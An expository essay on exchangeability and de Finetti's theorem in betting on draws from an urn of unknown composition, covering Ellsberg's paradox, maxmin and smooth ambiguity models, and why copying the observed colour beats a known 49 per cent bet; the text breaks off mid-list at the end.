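# Exchangeability and Bets on Draws from an Unknown Urn under Ambiguity

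## Urns, bets and ambiguity

Beliefs about repeated observations are exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to how likely they are. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti introduced exchangeability to explain how a person can reason from a sample to the next case, and a large part of Bayesian statistics rests on it. He assumed that a single probability measure describes the person's uncertainty. But many people who bet on an urn of unknown contents make choices that no single measure can produce. Decision theorists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty that a person does not describe by a single measure. Whether the order of the draws should still be irrelevant to that person, and what follows for her bets if it is, are questions about preferences. Most of them arise even in a small betting problem.

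An urn holds 100 balls, each of them green or yellow, and the bettor knows nothing more about it. The urn's composition is p, the share of green balls. Someone draws a ball, shows it, puts it back and shakes the urn, perhaps more than once. The bettor then takes one of three bets: that the next ball from this urn will be green, that it will be yellow, or a known bet, which wins with a stated chance q = 0.49. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) describes a laboratory version in which the known bet was on white from a second box of 49 white and 51 red balls, a winning bet paid $10, and the subjects saw two draws. The chance is 0.49 because at 0.50 a bettor who thought green and yellow equally likely would be indifferent among all three bets, and nothing could be inferred from her choice.

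### Acts, mixtures and betting rules

Payoffs are in utility, with 1 for the prize and 0 for no prize. Under expected utility theory, a lottery with a known probability q of winning therefore has expected utility q. Because there are only two outcomes, the bettor's attitude to risk doesn't affect her choice. As long as she prefers the prize to nothing, she maximizes expected utility by making winning as likely as possible.

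An act assigns a payoff between 0 and 1 to every possible sequence of draws. A bet is an act that pays either 1 or 0. The known bet depends on a ball from the other urn, which is not part of the sequence of green and yellow balls. One can add that ball to the sequence or, more briefly, give the known bet a payoff equal to its utility, 0.49, for every sequence.

In each sequence, the half-half mixture of two acts f and g, written ½f + ½g, pays the average of f's and g's payoffs. Epstein and Seo (2014), in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, give the usual interpretation, in which a fair coin decides after all the draws whether the bettor collects the payoff of f or that of g. If f is the bet on green and g is the bet on yellow on the same draw, exactly one of them wins, so the mixture pays ½ in every sequence. The mixture is a hedge in the investor's sense, because it replaces an unknown chance of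 winning with a known one.

A betting rule is a plan, fixed before any draw, that names the bet to take after each possible sample. G, Y and K denote the three bets, and g and y denote the draws. With one observed draw, a rule has two entries, the bet after g and the bet after y, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 rules. Each rule is itself an act, and the middle columns of the table give its payoff for each sequence of two draws, the observed one followed by the one that settles the bet.

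| Rule | gg | gy | yg | yy | Chance of winning at composition p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | p |
| GY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | p² + (1 − p)² |
| GK | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | p² + 0.49(1 − p) |
| YG | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2p(1 − p) |
| YY | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| YK | 0 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | p(1 − p) + 0.49(1 − p) |
| KG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 | 0.49p + p(1 − p) |
| KY | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 1 | 0.49p + (1 − p)² |
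| KK | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The last column weights the four payoffs by p², p(1 − p), (1 − p)p and (1 − p)², the probabilities of the four sequences when the draws are independent and the urn's composition stays fixed. The sequences gy and yg are equally likely, which is the simplest case of exchangeability. GY, the copying rule, bets on the colour just seen and wins with probability at least one half whatever the composition.

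Two observed draws give four possible samples, gg, gy, yg and yy, and therefore 3⁴ = 81 rules. With the ball from the known urn included, the two-draw problem has 16 possible sequences and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 acts that pay 1 or 0. The subjects of Kuzmics and colleagues could choose only 81 of these. An axiom about preferences applies to all 65,536, so it can settle a comparison between two rules using a third act that subjects were not offered.

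### Ellsberg's two urns

Take away the observed draws and what remains is nearly the problem that made ambiguity a subject of study. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people do not conform, and do not wish to conform, to the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage had laid down for rational choice. In one of them there are two urns of 100 balls, red and black. Urn I has them in an unknown ratio, and Urn II has exactly 50 of each. A bet on the right colour pays $100. Asked to choose between the colours within either urn, people are typically indifferent. Asked to choose between the urns, most of them, Ellsberg reported, would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and would also rather bet on black from Urn II than on black from Urn I. Suppose that a single probability P lay behind these two preferences:

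- Red from Urn II is better than red from Urn I, so P(red from I) < ½.
- Black from Urn II is better than black from Urn I, so P(black from I) < ½, and the two add up to less than 1, although every ball is red or black.

In the green and yellow problem, one choice is enough to show the same thing. A bettor who has seen no sample and chooses the known bet over a bet on either colour must assign each colour a probability of at most 0.49, which leaves at least 0.02 for a ball of neither colour.

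Ellsberg described his evidence as informal and noted that a small minority preferred the unknown urn. Epstein and Halevy (2017), in *Ambiguous Correlation*, write that many later experiments confirm the pattern he reported. But it is far from universal. When Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, offered 58 subjects the three bets with no prior draws, 26 took the known 49 per cent bet, 24 took green and 8 took yellow.

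### Three ways to value a bet

Suppose the bettor is sure that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and must value a single bet on green. Because payoffs are already in utility, expected utility is just the average payoff under her probability measure P, summed over the sequences s:

EU(f) = Σ P(s) f(s)

The bet on green is worth the average of p under her beliefs. If she considers the two colours equally likely, that average is 0.5. If she puts more weight on 0.3, green is worth less and yellow is worth more by the same amount. The two values always add up to 1, so the better bet is worth at least 0.5 and she never chooses the known bet.

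Maxmin expected utility replaces the single measure by a set C of them, the priors, and ranks an act by its lowest expected utility over the set:

MEU(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) f(s)

The modern form of this criterion comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. If p can be anywhere in [0.3, 0.7], the bet on green is worth 0.3, its chance at the lowest p, and the bet on yellow is also worth 0.3, its chance at the highest p. The known bet is worth 0.49, so she takes it. Because she judges the two colours by different compositions, the arithmetic that ruled out a single probability does not apply here.

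Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from axioms, of which the two most interesting are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence requires that a preference between f and g survive when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a constant act. Expected utility requires this for mixtures with any act, and the example shows why an ambiguity-averse bettor would refuse. She is indifferent between the bets on green and yellow, each worth 0.3 to her. If both are mixed half and half with the bet on yellow, the first becomes a sure ½ while the second is still worth 0.3, so she now prefers the first. A constant act cannot hedge a bet, so mixing with one gives her no such reason to change her preference. Uncertainty aversion requires that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. Together with a complete and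 transitive ranking, continuity, and the requirement that an act at least as good in every state be at least as good overall, these axioms hold exactly when some closed and convex set C represents her preferences through the formula. This set is unique unless she is indifferent among all acts.

An interval such as [0.3, 0.7] may reflect what a person believes, how cautious she is, or some blend of the two, so the theorem does not support reading C as a list of the compositions she thinks possible. A second bettor might think any p from 0 to 1 possible and value an act at 0.7 times its worst expected utility plus 0.3 times its best. She would put green and yellow at 0.3 each, and would rank every act on a single draw just as the first bettor does. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in their survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report the same kind of coincidence for another of Ellsberg's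 urns.

The wish to separate these led to the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, which averages a transformed expected utility over the measures that the person thinks relevant:

V(f) = Σ μ(P) φ(EU of f under P)

Here μ is her belief about which measure is right, and φ is an increasing function whose curvature represents her attitude to ambiguity. A linear φ gives expected utility, a concave one means aversion to ambiguity, and Klibanoff and colleagues treat maxmin as the extreme case in which that aversion is infinite. Suppose φ is the square root. If she thinks p is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances, green scores (√0.3 + √0.7)/2 ≈ 0.692. The known bet scores √0.49 = 0.7, so she takes the known bet. If she spreads her belief evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, green scores about 0.702 and she bets on green. Her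 attitude and the range of p are the same in both cases, but with the even spread she is no longer willing to give up a full percentage point in her chance of winning to avoid the ambiguity. Maxmin values green the same in both cases, since it uses only the ends of the interval.

### Choosing a rule in advance and choosing a bet later

All of these criteria value the mixture of green and yellow at ½, which is more than the known bet's 49 per cent. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned this into an objection to Ellsberg in 1961. Someone who tosses a fair coin and bets on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so Raiffa saw no reason to settle for the known bet.

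Kuzmics and colleagues consider several possible answers: the idea may not occur to the bettor, she may not follow the argument, or she may have no coin. She may also be unable to commit herself to the coin's result, which is the answer that matters most for what follows. Once the coin has landed heads, she holds a plain bet on green. A maxmin bettor with the interval [0.3, 0.7] values that bet at 0.3, and she would like to toss again or switch to the known bet. If the experimenter offers the coin as an option and carries out its result, the known bet is strictly worse than another available option, so no model of ambiguity aversion that respects such dominance permits choosing it. Those models do permit it if the bettor has to toss the coin and then place the bet herself.

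Their experiment offered the coin as a fourth option to some subjects but not others, and showed some subjects two short videos before they chose. One video described the coin before the toss, when it wins half the time whichever ball comes up. The other described it after the toss, when no known chance of winning remains. Among subjects who saw both videos, 35 of 60 took the known bet when the coin was not offered, but only 13 of 56 did when it was. The authors decided to test that contrast only after seeing the data, so it deserves some caution, though the gap is large. The result suggests that many people who take the known bet do so because they cannot secure the hedge, and would accept the hedge if someone else held them to it. The choices of the 13 who took the known bet even with the coin available fit no model that respects dominance.

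A sample can serve the same purpose as the coin, because a betting rule lets the observed draws decide which colour to back. As with the coin, the choice looks different before and after the draw. In advance, a bettor who will observe one draw compares nine acts, each with payoffs after a green draw and after a yellow one, and a good prospect in one case can offset a poor prospect in the other. After a green draw, she compares three bets using her updated beliefs. For an expected utility maximiser who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the two procedures agree, and the best rule consists of the bets she would choose after seeing the draw.

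Under ambiguity, the bet someone plans can differ from the one she later makes, as an example in Machina and Siniscalchi shows. An urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. If the ball drawn is yellow, the bettor wins. If it is not, she is told so and then bets on red or black. The plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a known chance of 2/3. The plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which could have a chance as low as 1/3. A maxmin bettor therefore plans to bet on black. But if she learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule separately to each prior in her set, red has a chance of at least 1/3 while black's could be zero, so she bets on red. Suppose she foresees this and is offered, before the draw, an even chance of the prize instead. She accepts because continuing is worth only 1/3 to her, although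 it would be worth 2/3 if she could commit to betting on black.

For this reason, it matters how an experimenter asks the question. Kuzmics and colleagues had each subject choose a bet for each of the four possible samples before anyone drew a ball, then carried out the bet that matched the sample. Subjects could not revise their choices after seeing the sample, so theories of choice among acts apply directly to their answers. Someone who chooses the known bet only after seeing the sample reveals less, because she might have agreed beforehand to a rule that never uses that bet.

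## De Finetti's theorem as a condition on preferences

A bettor who considers gy and yg equally likely has exchangeable beliefs about two draws. An experimenter can't observe her probabilities directly, only which act she picks, so de Finetti's condition has to be restated as a condition on acts before anyone can ask whether an ambiguity-averse bettor satisfies it.

For an act f and a rearrangement π of finitely many draws, the reordered act πf pays on each sequence what f would pay if the draws had come in the rearranged order. If f is the bet on green and then yellow, and π swaps the first two draws, then πf is the bet on yellow and then green. Betting rules can be reordered in the same way. The rule GK backs green after a green draw and takes the known bet after a yellow one, so it pays 1, 0, 0.49 and 0.49 on gg, gy, yg and yy. Its reordering pays 1, 0.49, 0 and 0.49 on the same sequences.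 To get these payoffs, someone would look at the second ball and then bet on the first, which is possible only if a helper keeps the first ball covered. The copying rule pays 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the swap does not change it.

Symmetry is the axiom that the bettor is indifferent between f and πf for every act f and every such rearrangement. For an expected utility maximizer, as Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, note, Symmetry holds exactly when her probability measure P is exchangeable. Both directions take only a few lines:

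- Suppose P is exchangeable. The expected utility of πf adds up the same payoffs as that of f, with each payoff now attached to a reordered sequence. A sequence and its reordering are equally likely, so the two sums are equal.
- Suppose Symmetry holds. The bet on gy is a reordering of the bet on yg, so she is indifferent between them. The expected utility of a bet is its chance of winning, so P(gy) = P(yg). Every finite sequence has a bet of this kind, and the same argument applies to all of them.

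The second argument uses only bets on particular sequences. With a single measure, these bets are enough, because the probabilities of the sequences determine the value of every other act. But a bettor with many priors could be indifferent among all such bets and still rank more complicated acts in ways that violate Symmetry.

Exchangeability is a strong restriction. There are 2ᴺ possible sequences of N draws, and an arbitrary probability measure over them takes 2ᴺ − 1 numbers to describe. Poirier (2010) explains in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* that an exchangeable measure takes only N. For ten draws, the count falls from 1,023 to 10. The N numbers are the chance q₁ that the first draw is green, the chance q₂ that the first two are both green, and so on. The chance of green, yellow, yellow, for example, is q₁ − 2q₂ + q₃.

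### Exchangeable draws as a mixture

Suppose now that the draws could go on without end, and that the bettor's beliefs about every finite stretch of them are exchangeable. The theorem that de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, made the centre of his account of induction concerns exactly this case. There is then one and only one probability measure μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular sequence of n draws containing k greens has probability

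P(sequence) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p), with p running from 0 to 1.

For a fixed p, the expression under the integral is the probability of the sequence when the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), each green with chance p. An exchangeable bettor therefore bets as if someone had first picked p according to μ and then made i.i.d. draws with that p. Conversely, anyone who bets this way is exchangeable, because the expression depends only on the number of greens in the sequence.

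In the urn problem, p describes the urn's composition. If the bettor knows that the draws come with replacement from the same 100 balls, μ is a distribution over the 101 possible compositions, and the integral is a sum of 101 terms. The theorem shows that she can also start with bets on colours alone, without considering the urn's composition. If she satisfies Symmetry, those bets already imply a prior over p. Poirier stresses that the theorem derives this prior rather than assuming it.

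Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, extended the result from two colours to far more general outcomes. A probability distribution for one draw then replaces the single number p. With three colours, for example, the distribution consists of three shares that add up to 1.

One can prove the two-colour theorem by imagining larger and larger urns. Let n be the number of draws of interest, and consider the first N draws, where N is much larger than n. Suppose m of these N draws are green. By exchangeability, every arrangement of the m greens among the N places is equally likely. So, given m, the first n draws are distributed like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, m of which are green.

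When N is large, removing a few balls hardly changes the mix of colours among the rest. If half the balls are green, the chance that the first two drawn without replacement are both green is 0.222 with 10 balls, 0.2475 with 100 and 0.24975 with 1,000, compared with 0.25 with replacement. More generally, the probability of any fixed sequence with k greens in n draws approaches (m/N)ᵏ(1 − m/N)ⁿ⁻ᵏ as N grows.

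The bettor doesn't know m, so her probability for the sequence is an average over her beliefs about the share m/N. Each N gives one distribution for that share. These distributions all lie on the interval from 0 to 1, so some subsequence converges to a limit μ. μ is unique because the chances of one green, two greens in a row, three in a row and so on are the averages of p, p², p³ and so on under μ, and those averages determine a distribution on a bounded interval.

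The limit of m/N is the long-run share of greens, which nobody observes. A ranking of all acts includes bets on events that no finite number of draws can settle, such as whether this share exceeds one half. Epstein and Seo acknowledge this difficulty, which also troubled de Finetti. Their central axioms compare only acts that depend on finitely many draws, and the argument above for an exchangeable P also used only bets on finitely many draws.

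### What one draw says about the next

The simplest prior treats every p between 0 and 1 alike. With a uniform μ the integral for a sequence with k greens in n draws is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. To find the chance that the next draw is green, divide the probability of the sequence with one more green by the probability of the sequence itself:

[(k + 1)!(n − k)!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!] = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

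This is Laplace's rule of succession. Before any draw the chance of green is 1/2, after one green it is 2/3, and after two greens it is 3/4. After one of each it is 1/2 again. After 70 greens in 100 draws it is 71/102, or about 0.696, close to the observed share. The rule is a very good approximation for the urn of 100 balls. With equal weight on each of the 101 compositions, the chance of green after one green is 0.67 instead of 0.667.

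Other priors give other rates of learning. If μ is a beta distribution with positive parameters a and b, the chance becomes (k + a)/(n + a + b), as though the bettor had already seen a greens and b yellows. The uniform prior has a = b = 1. A bettor with a = b = 50 also starts at one half, but a single green draw moves her only to 51/101, or 0.505. Symmetry fixes the form of her beliefs but not how much she learns from a draw. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, describes a second way to derive these rules, used by the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson and later by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. They assumed exchangeability and also that the chance of an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred and on the number of trials, so they needed no prior over p.

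An urn described by Poirier shows that a bettor can act as if she faced a fixed urn of unknown composition even when she knows that she doesn't. The urn, known as a Pólya urn, starts with one green ball and one yellow. After each draw, the ball is put back with another of the same colour, so the composition keeps changing. Yet gg has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and gy and yg have probability 1/6 each, the same as for a fixed urn with a uniform prior over its composition. The probabilities also match for sequences of any other length. A bettor who knows that she faces a Pólya urn therefore places the same value on every act as one who faces a fixed urn with that prior, so one cannot tell from a bettor's preferences which of the two urns she has in mind.

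In every one of these examples a green draw makes the next green more likely, or at least no less likely. This holds for any μ. Score a green draw as 1 and a yellow draw as 0, and write E for the average under μ. The covariance between two draws is the chance that both are green minus the product of their separate chances:

Cov = P(gg) − P(g)² = E(p²) − (E(p))² = Var(p) ≥ 0.

So the draws are dependent only because the bettor is uncertain about the composition. If she is sure of p, the variance of p is zero and she learns nothing from a sample. Under the uniform prior, the variance is 1/12 and the correlation between any two draws is 1/3. If she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the variance is 0.04, and one green draw raises the chance of green on the next from 0.5 to 0.58.

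Her beliefs about the remaining draws are still exchangeable after any sample, so the argument applies again at each step. An expected utility maximizer who satisfies Symmetry over an unlimited sequence therefore cannot think that yellow is "due" after a run of greens.

### Draws from an urn that runs out

If an urn holds one green ball and one yellow ball and both are drawn without replacement, the sequences gy and yg each have probability 1/2, so the bettor's beliefs are exchangeable. But they are not a mixture of i.i.d. draws, because yellow is certain to follow green and green to follow yellow. In a mixture, the average of p² would have to be 0 because two greens are impossible, so μ would put all its weight on p = 0. Two yellows are also impossible, so μ would have to put all its weight on p = 1 as well, which is a contradiction. The covariance between the draws is −1/4, whereas under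 a mixture it would equal the variance of p, which cannot be negative. A bettor who followed the copying rule would lose every time.

The example works only if there is no third draw. If a third draw were exchangeable with the first two, every pair would be certain to differ, which is impossible because at least two of any three draws of two colours must match. More generally, the variance of the number of greens in N exchangeable draws cannot be negative, so the correlation between any two of them is at least −1/(N − 1). Draws without replacement from an urn of 100 balls, half of them green, reach the bound of −1/99. As N grows, the bound rises to zero, which also shows why exchangeable draws that could go on forever have no negative correlation.

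A finite exchangeable sequence is still exactly a mixture of samples without replacement, as the first step of the proof established. Its distance from a mixture of i.i.d. draws depends on how much of the sequence one considers. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, showed that the distribution of the first k of n exchangeable draws, with c possible outcomes, is within 2ck/n of the closest i.i.d. mixture. When the number of outcomes may be infinite, their bound is k(k − 1)/n. Their main tool was a bound on the difference between sampling with and without replacement, a comparison the proof above also uses. They gave examples showing that neither rate can be improved.

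With two colours, the first bound is 4k/n, so the chance of winning any bet on the k draws can differ by at most 4k/n between the two distributions. If a bettor observes two draws and a third settles the bet, k = 3. If these draws belong to an exchangeable sequence of 100, the first bound is 0.12 and the other, also valid for two colours, is 0.06. If the sequence could run to a million draws, 4k/n is 0.000012. The actual gap is often much smaller than the bound. For two greens from a half-green urn of 100 balls, the gap computed earlier was 0.0025. In *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) review the later results and prove two new bounds for exchangeable draws with values in arbitrary spaces. These bounds do not depend on the size or dimension of the space.

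With many possible outcomes and a sequence of fixed length, the gap between exchangeability and i.i.d. draws can be very large. Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, takes N balls numbered from 1 to N and draws them all without replacement. The draws are exchangeable, and each number is certain to appear exactly once. Under i.i.d. draws from any distribution, the probability of that outcome is at most N!/Nᴺ, which is already about 0.006 for seven balls. For an infinite sequence, by contrast, Vovk shows that a test is a test of i.i.d. draws at a given significance level if and only if it is a test of exchangeability at that level.

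Vovk also recalls the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's view that infinite sequences have no empirical content, because nobody ever observes one. But the theorem only requires the bettor to be willing to extend her beliefs to any number of further draws while keeping them exchangeable, so the lack of an endless experiment is not a serious objection. Extending them this way is natural when someone puts each ball back and shakes the urn before the next draw, but if the balls stay out, she can't do it beyond the last ball.

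### Learning, agreement and the shared law

The theorem made exchangeability important because it ties personal beliefs to observed frequencies. Suppose one bettor has the uniform prior and another has a = 9 and b = 1, and so starts out 90 per cent confident of green. After 3 greens in 10 draws, the first puts the chance of green at 0.33 and the second at 0.60. After 300 greens in 1,000 draws, their estimates are 0.300 and 0.306. The estimates converge even though the bettors agree only that order is irrelevant and that every composition is possible.

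Agreement of this kind also depends on the second condition. A bettor who is certain that the urn is half green will go on saying 0.5 whatever she sees. One whose prior covers only compositions from 0.3 to 0.7 will end up near 0.3 if the true share is 0.2, since that is the nearest value she allows. Exchangeability also guarantees nothing about the urn itself. As Poirier notes, the theorem commits a person to believing that the share of greens will converge, but her belief may be wrong. Poirier lists a solution to Hume's problem of induction among the theorem's benefits, but the solution is conditional. The theorem gives a reason to learn from a sample to anyone who judges that order is irrelevant and has not made up her mind about p, but it offers no argument for that judgement.

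The theorem also makes a less obvious assumption. Every draw in the representation has the same p, so the bettor is sure that a single law governs all the draws, even if she is unsure which one. It is odd that this certainty follows from the modest-sounding judgement that the labels on the draws are uninformative.

Epstein and Seo consider a coin that different people toss in turn. The coin's bias stays the same, but each person's technique may matter, and the bettor knows little about technique and has no reason to tell one person from another. Similarly, suppose that before each draw someone secretly tosses a fair coin to decide whether the ball will come from an urn that is 30 per cent green or one that is 70 per cent green. An expected utility maximizer who knows this averages the two and treats every draw as an independent even chance, so she bets as she would on an urn that she knew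 to be half green. She knows that the urn may differ from draw to draw, but her ranking of acts does not reflect this.

If she knows the odds of the secret toss, this seems right. If she has no idea how the draws might differ, she may want to be cautious, and under expected utility she cannot combine this caution with Symmetry. Epstein and Seo, who build on a criticism by the statistician Peter Walley, conclude that the problem is expected utility and that Symmetry itself is a weak assumption. The proof supports their conclusion, because Symmetry alone requires only that two acts be equally good, and the step from there to the probability of every sequence relies on the single measure P.

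### Is exchangeability a requirement of rationality?

If Symmetry were a requirement of rationality, any bettor who violated it would be making a mistake, and a theory of ambiguity would have to preserve it. Carnap's early work on inductive logic points towards the view that a rational person with no evidence about the order of the outcomes must treat order as irrelevant. De Finetti disagreed. As Huttegger explains, he saw exchangeability as a personal judgement about the structure of a learning problem, based on knowledge of the problem rather than ignorance of it. Once someone had made that judgement, rationality required her predictions to be consistent with it. A person therefore contradicts herself if she applies the rule of succession while denying that order is irrelevant, but not merely by declining to judge that order is irrelevant.

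Not all statisticians have followed de Finetti here. Poirier quotes the view, from a well-known textbook by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, that in practice "ignorance implies exchangeability". The urn suits de Finetti's reading better. The bettor doesn't know the urn's composition, but she is entitled to ignore order because she knows that the person drawing puts each ball back and shakes the urn well. If she suspected that this person left each ball on top and then took whichever ball was on top, she should expect runs of one colour and prefer a bet on ggyy to a bet on gygy.

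In 2025 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argued in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* that a reasonable person who knows nothing about the source of a sequence should not have exchangeable beliefs. Suppose the first 20 results alternate strictly between heads and tails, starting with heads. Schwarz thinks the next result is then more likely to be heads than tails, because the sequence may well continue to alternate. An irregular sequence of ten heads and ten tails gives no such reason to expect heads. But the two sequences are reorderings of each other, so a bettor with exchangeable beliefs must give heads the same probability after both.

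A very small suspicion is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a bettor on green and yellow gives a one-in-a-million chance to strict alternation starting with green, and otherwise holds the uniform prior. The uniform prior gives any particular sequence of ten greens and ten yellows a probability of about one in 3.9 million. So after 20 alternating draws, strict alternation is nearly four times as likely as the alternative, and she should put the chance that the next draw is green at about 0.90, while the rule of succession gives 0.50. Her preferences violate Symmetry even before the first draw, because a bet on the alternating sequence is nearly five times as likely to win as a bet on an irregular reordering of it.

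The usual reply is to weaken the symmetry. De Finetti studied a version of partial exchangeability that divides the draws into types and treats only reorderings within a type as irrelevant. The betting problem already requires this if the sequence includes the ball from the known urn, because nobody would treat that ball as interchangeable with the others. Partially exchangeable beliefs are again a mixture of independent draws, with a separate p for each type. The values of p may be related in the prior, so draws from one urn can change beliefs about another.

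Alternation requires a different version of exchangeability, Markov exchangeability. Under this condition, two sequences are equally likely if they start with the same colour and contain each kind of step (green to green, green to yellow and so on) the same number of times. If the bettor is also sure that the first colour will keep coming back, such beliefs amount to a mixture of processes in which the chance of green depends on the colour just drawn. In the 20 alternating draws, green followed yellow all nine times that it could. With a uniform prior on the chance of green after yellow, the probability of green on the next draw is 10/11. A bettor with Markov exchangeable beliefs can therefore expect the alternation to continue.

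Schwarz rejects this reply. The weaker symmetry handles alternation, but not a repeating pattern such as green, green, yellow. In that pattern green follows green about half the time, so a bettor who considers only the previous draw will give green a probability near one half after every green, even though the pattern determines the next draw. If she considered longer blocks, she would still miss patterns longer than those blocks. Schwarz thinks that a rational person's beliefs combine several hypotheses, including stable chances, dependence on the previous result and fixed patterns, and that the combination has none of these symmetries.

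Schwarz suggests, on de Finetti's behalf, setting the patterns aside by supposing that the person divides her belief between a finite list of simple patterned sequences and a mixture of i.i.d. draws. Given that the sequence is not on the list, de Finetti's representation still holds. Schwarz adds that the person's beliefs are not strictly exchangeable even then, because excluding the list removes patterned sequences but leaves in their irregular reorderings. This concedes too much, because an i.i.d. mixture gives probability zero to any single infinite sequence that contains both colours. Removing finitely many such sequences therefore changes no probabilities, and what remains is strictly exchangeable.

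The objection seriously weakens the view that ignorance makes exchangeability compulsory. It does much less damage to de Finetti's own position, on which a person who suspects a pattern has not judged the draws exchangeable. It also has little effect on the small betting problems. After one green and one yellow, the bettor with the one-in-a-million suspicion raises her probability of green by about three parts in a million, far too little to affect a choice between an even chance and a known chance of 0.49.

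## Why betting on the observed colour beats a known chance below one half

A bettor who will see one draw before betting can decide in advance to bet on whatever colour comes up. This copying rule wins when the second ball matches the first. If the first ball goes back in the urn, the two balls match with probability at least one half, whatever the urn contains. Always taking the known bet wins with probability 0.49, so copying is better for every composition of the urn. This comparison doesn't depend on beliefs about which compositions are likely, so it also applies to ambiguity-averse bettors.

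### The chance that two draws match

Write the composition as p = ½ + d, so that d measures how far the urn is from an even split. Two greens have chance (½ + d)² and two yellows have chance (½ − d)². When the squares are multiplied out, the terms in d cancel:

p² + (1 − p)² = (½ + d)² + (½ − d)² = ½ + 2d² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

A square is never negative, so the chance is at least one half, and it equals one half only for an evenly split urn.

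| Composition p | Copying rule | Known bet | Advantage of copying | Always betting on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

When p = 0.3, 30 per cent of first draws are green. A bettor following the copying rule then backs green, which wins 30 per cent of the time. The other 70 per cent of first draws are yellow, and she then backs yellow, which wins 70 per cent of the time. Her overall chance of winning is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. The rule works because the first draw is usually the more common colour, so she does not need to know which colour that is.

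Copying the observed colour beats the known bet at every composition only if the known chance is below one half. If the known chance were 0.51, the known bet would do better than copying for p between about 0.43 and 0.57 and worse elsewhere, so a bettor's choice would depend on what she thought about the urn.

The same algebra covers any rule that always backs a colour. Let m be the chance, at composition p, that the sample leads the bettor to back green. Given p, the next draw is independent of the sample, so the rule wins with chance

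mp + (1 − m)(1 − p) = ½ + 2(m − ½)(p − ½).

A rule of this kind therefore guarantees at least a one-half chance of winning if it bets on green at least half the time when green is more common, and at most half the time when yellow is more common. Copying the observed colour meets this condition because it has m = p. Always betting on green has m = 1, so it fails the condition whenever yellow is more common.

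### Two observed draws

With two observed draws, it is natural to follow the majority and let the first draw break a tie. In the notation for rules that lists the bets after gg, gy, yg and yy, this is GGYY. The second draw never changes the bet. If the draws agree, the majority colour is the colour of the first draw, and if they differ, the first draw decides. The winning chance is

p³ + p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ = p² + (1 − p)²,

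the same as with one draw. A third observed draw does help. Following the majority of three wins with chance 0.614 at p = 0.3, compared with 0.58 for copying, though at p = 0.5 no sample can raise the chance above one half.

How the rule breaks ties matters. Suppose the bettor always backs green after a mixed sample, which gives the rule GGGY. At p = 1/3 she backs green with chance 5/9 although yellow is more common, and her chance of winning is 13/27, or about 0.481, which is worse than the known bet.

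The rule GKKY follows the sample when both draws agree and takes the known bet when they differ. A cautious bettor might choose it because she considers one green and one yellow uninformative. Her chance of winning is 0.02p(1 − p) lower than under GGYY, because mixed samples occur with chance 2p(1 − p) and, after one, GGYY wins 50 per cent of the time while the known bet wins 49 per cent. GKKY therefore does worse whenever the urn contains both colours, but never by more than half a percentage point, or five cents of expected winnings on a $10 prize.

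In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics and colleagues say that one rule dominates another if it wins at least as often at every composition, and strictly more often at every composition except perhaps p = 0 and p = 1. They prove that any rule that takes the known bet after two or more of the four samples is dominated. That disposes of 33 of the 81 rules. Their proof goes case by case, but one idea runs through all the cases. Any two samples differ in at least one draw, so after those two samples the bettor can copy that draw instead of taking the known bet. If the samples are gg and gy, for example, she copies the second draw, and her chance of winning rises by

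p × [p² + (1 − p)² − 0.49].

The bracket is at least 0.01, so she gains unless the urn has no green balls, in which case neither sample can occur.

### Why different attitudes to ambiguity lead to the same choice

Maxmin expected utility, the smooth model and expected utility all rank copying above always taking the known bet, provided they evaluate each rule by its chances of winning at the various compositions, although they often rank single bets differently. Under any prior μ over compositions, copying wins with chance ½ + 2E(p − ½)², where E is the average under μ. This is at least 0.01 higher than the known bet's chance.

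- A maxmin bettor looks at the lowest of these values over her set of priors. For copying the lowest is at least 0.50, and for the known bet it is 0.49.
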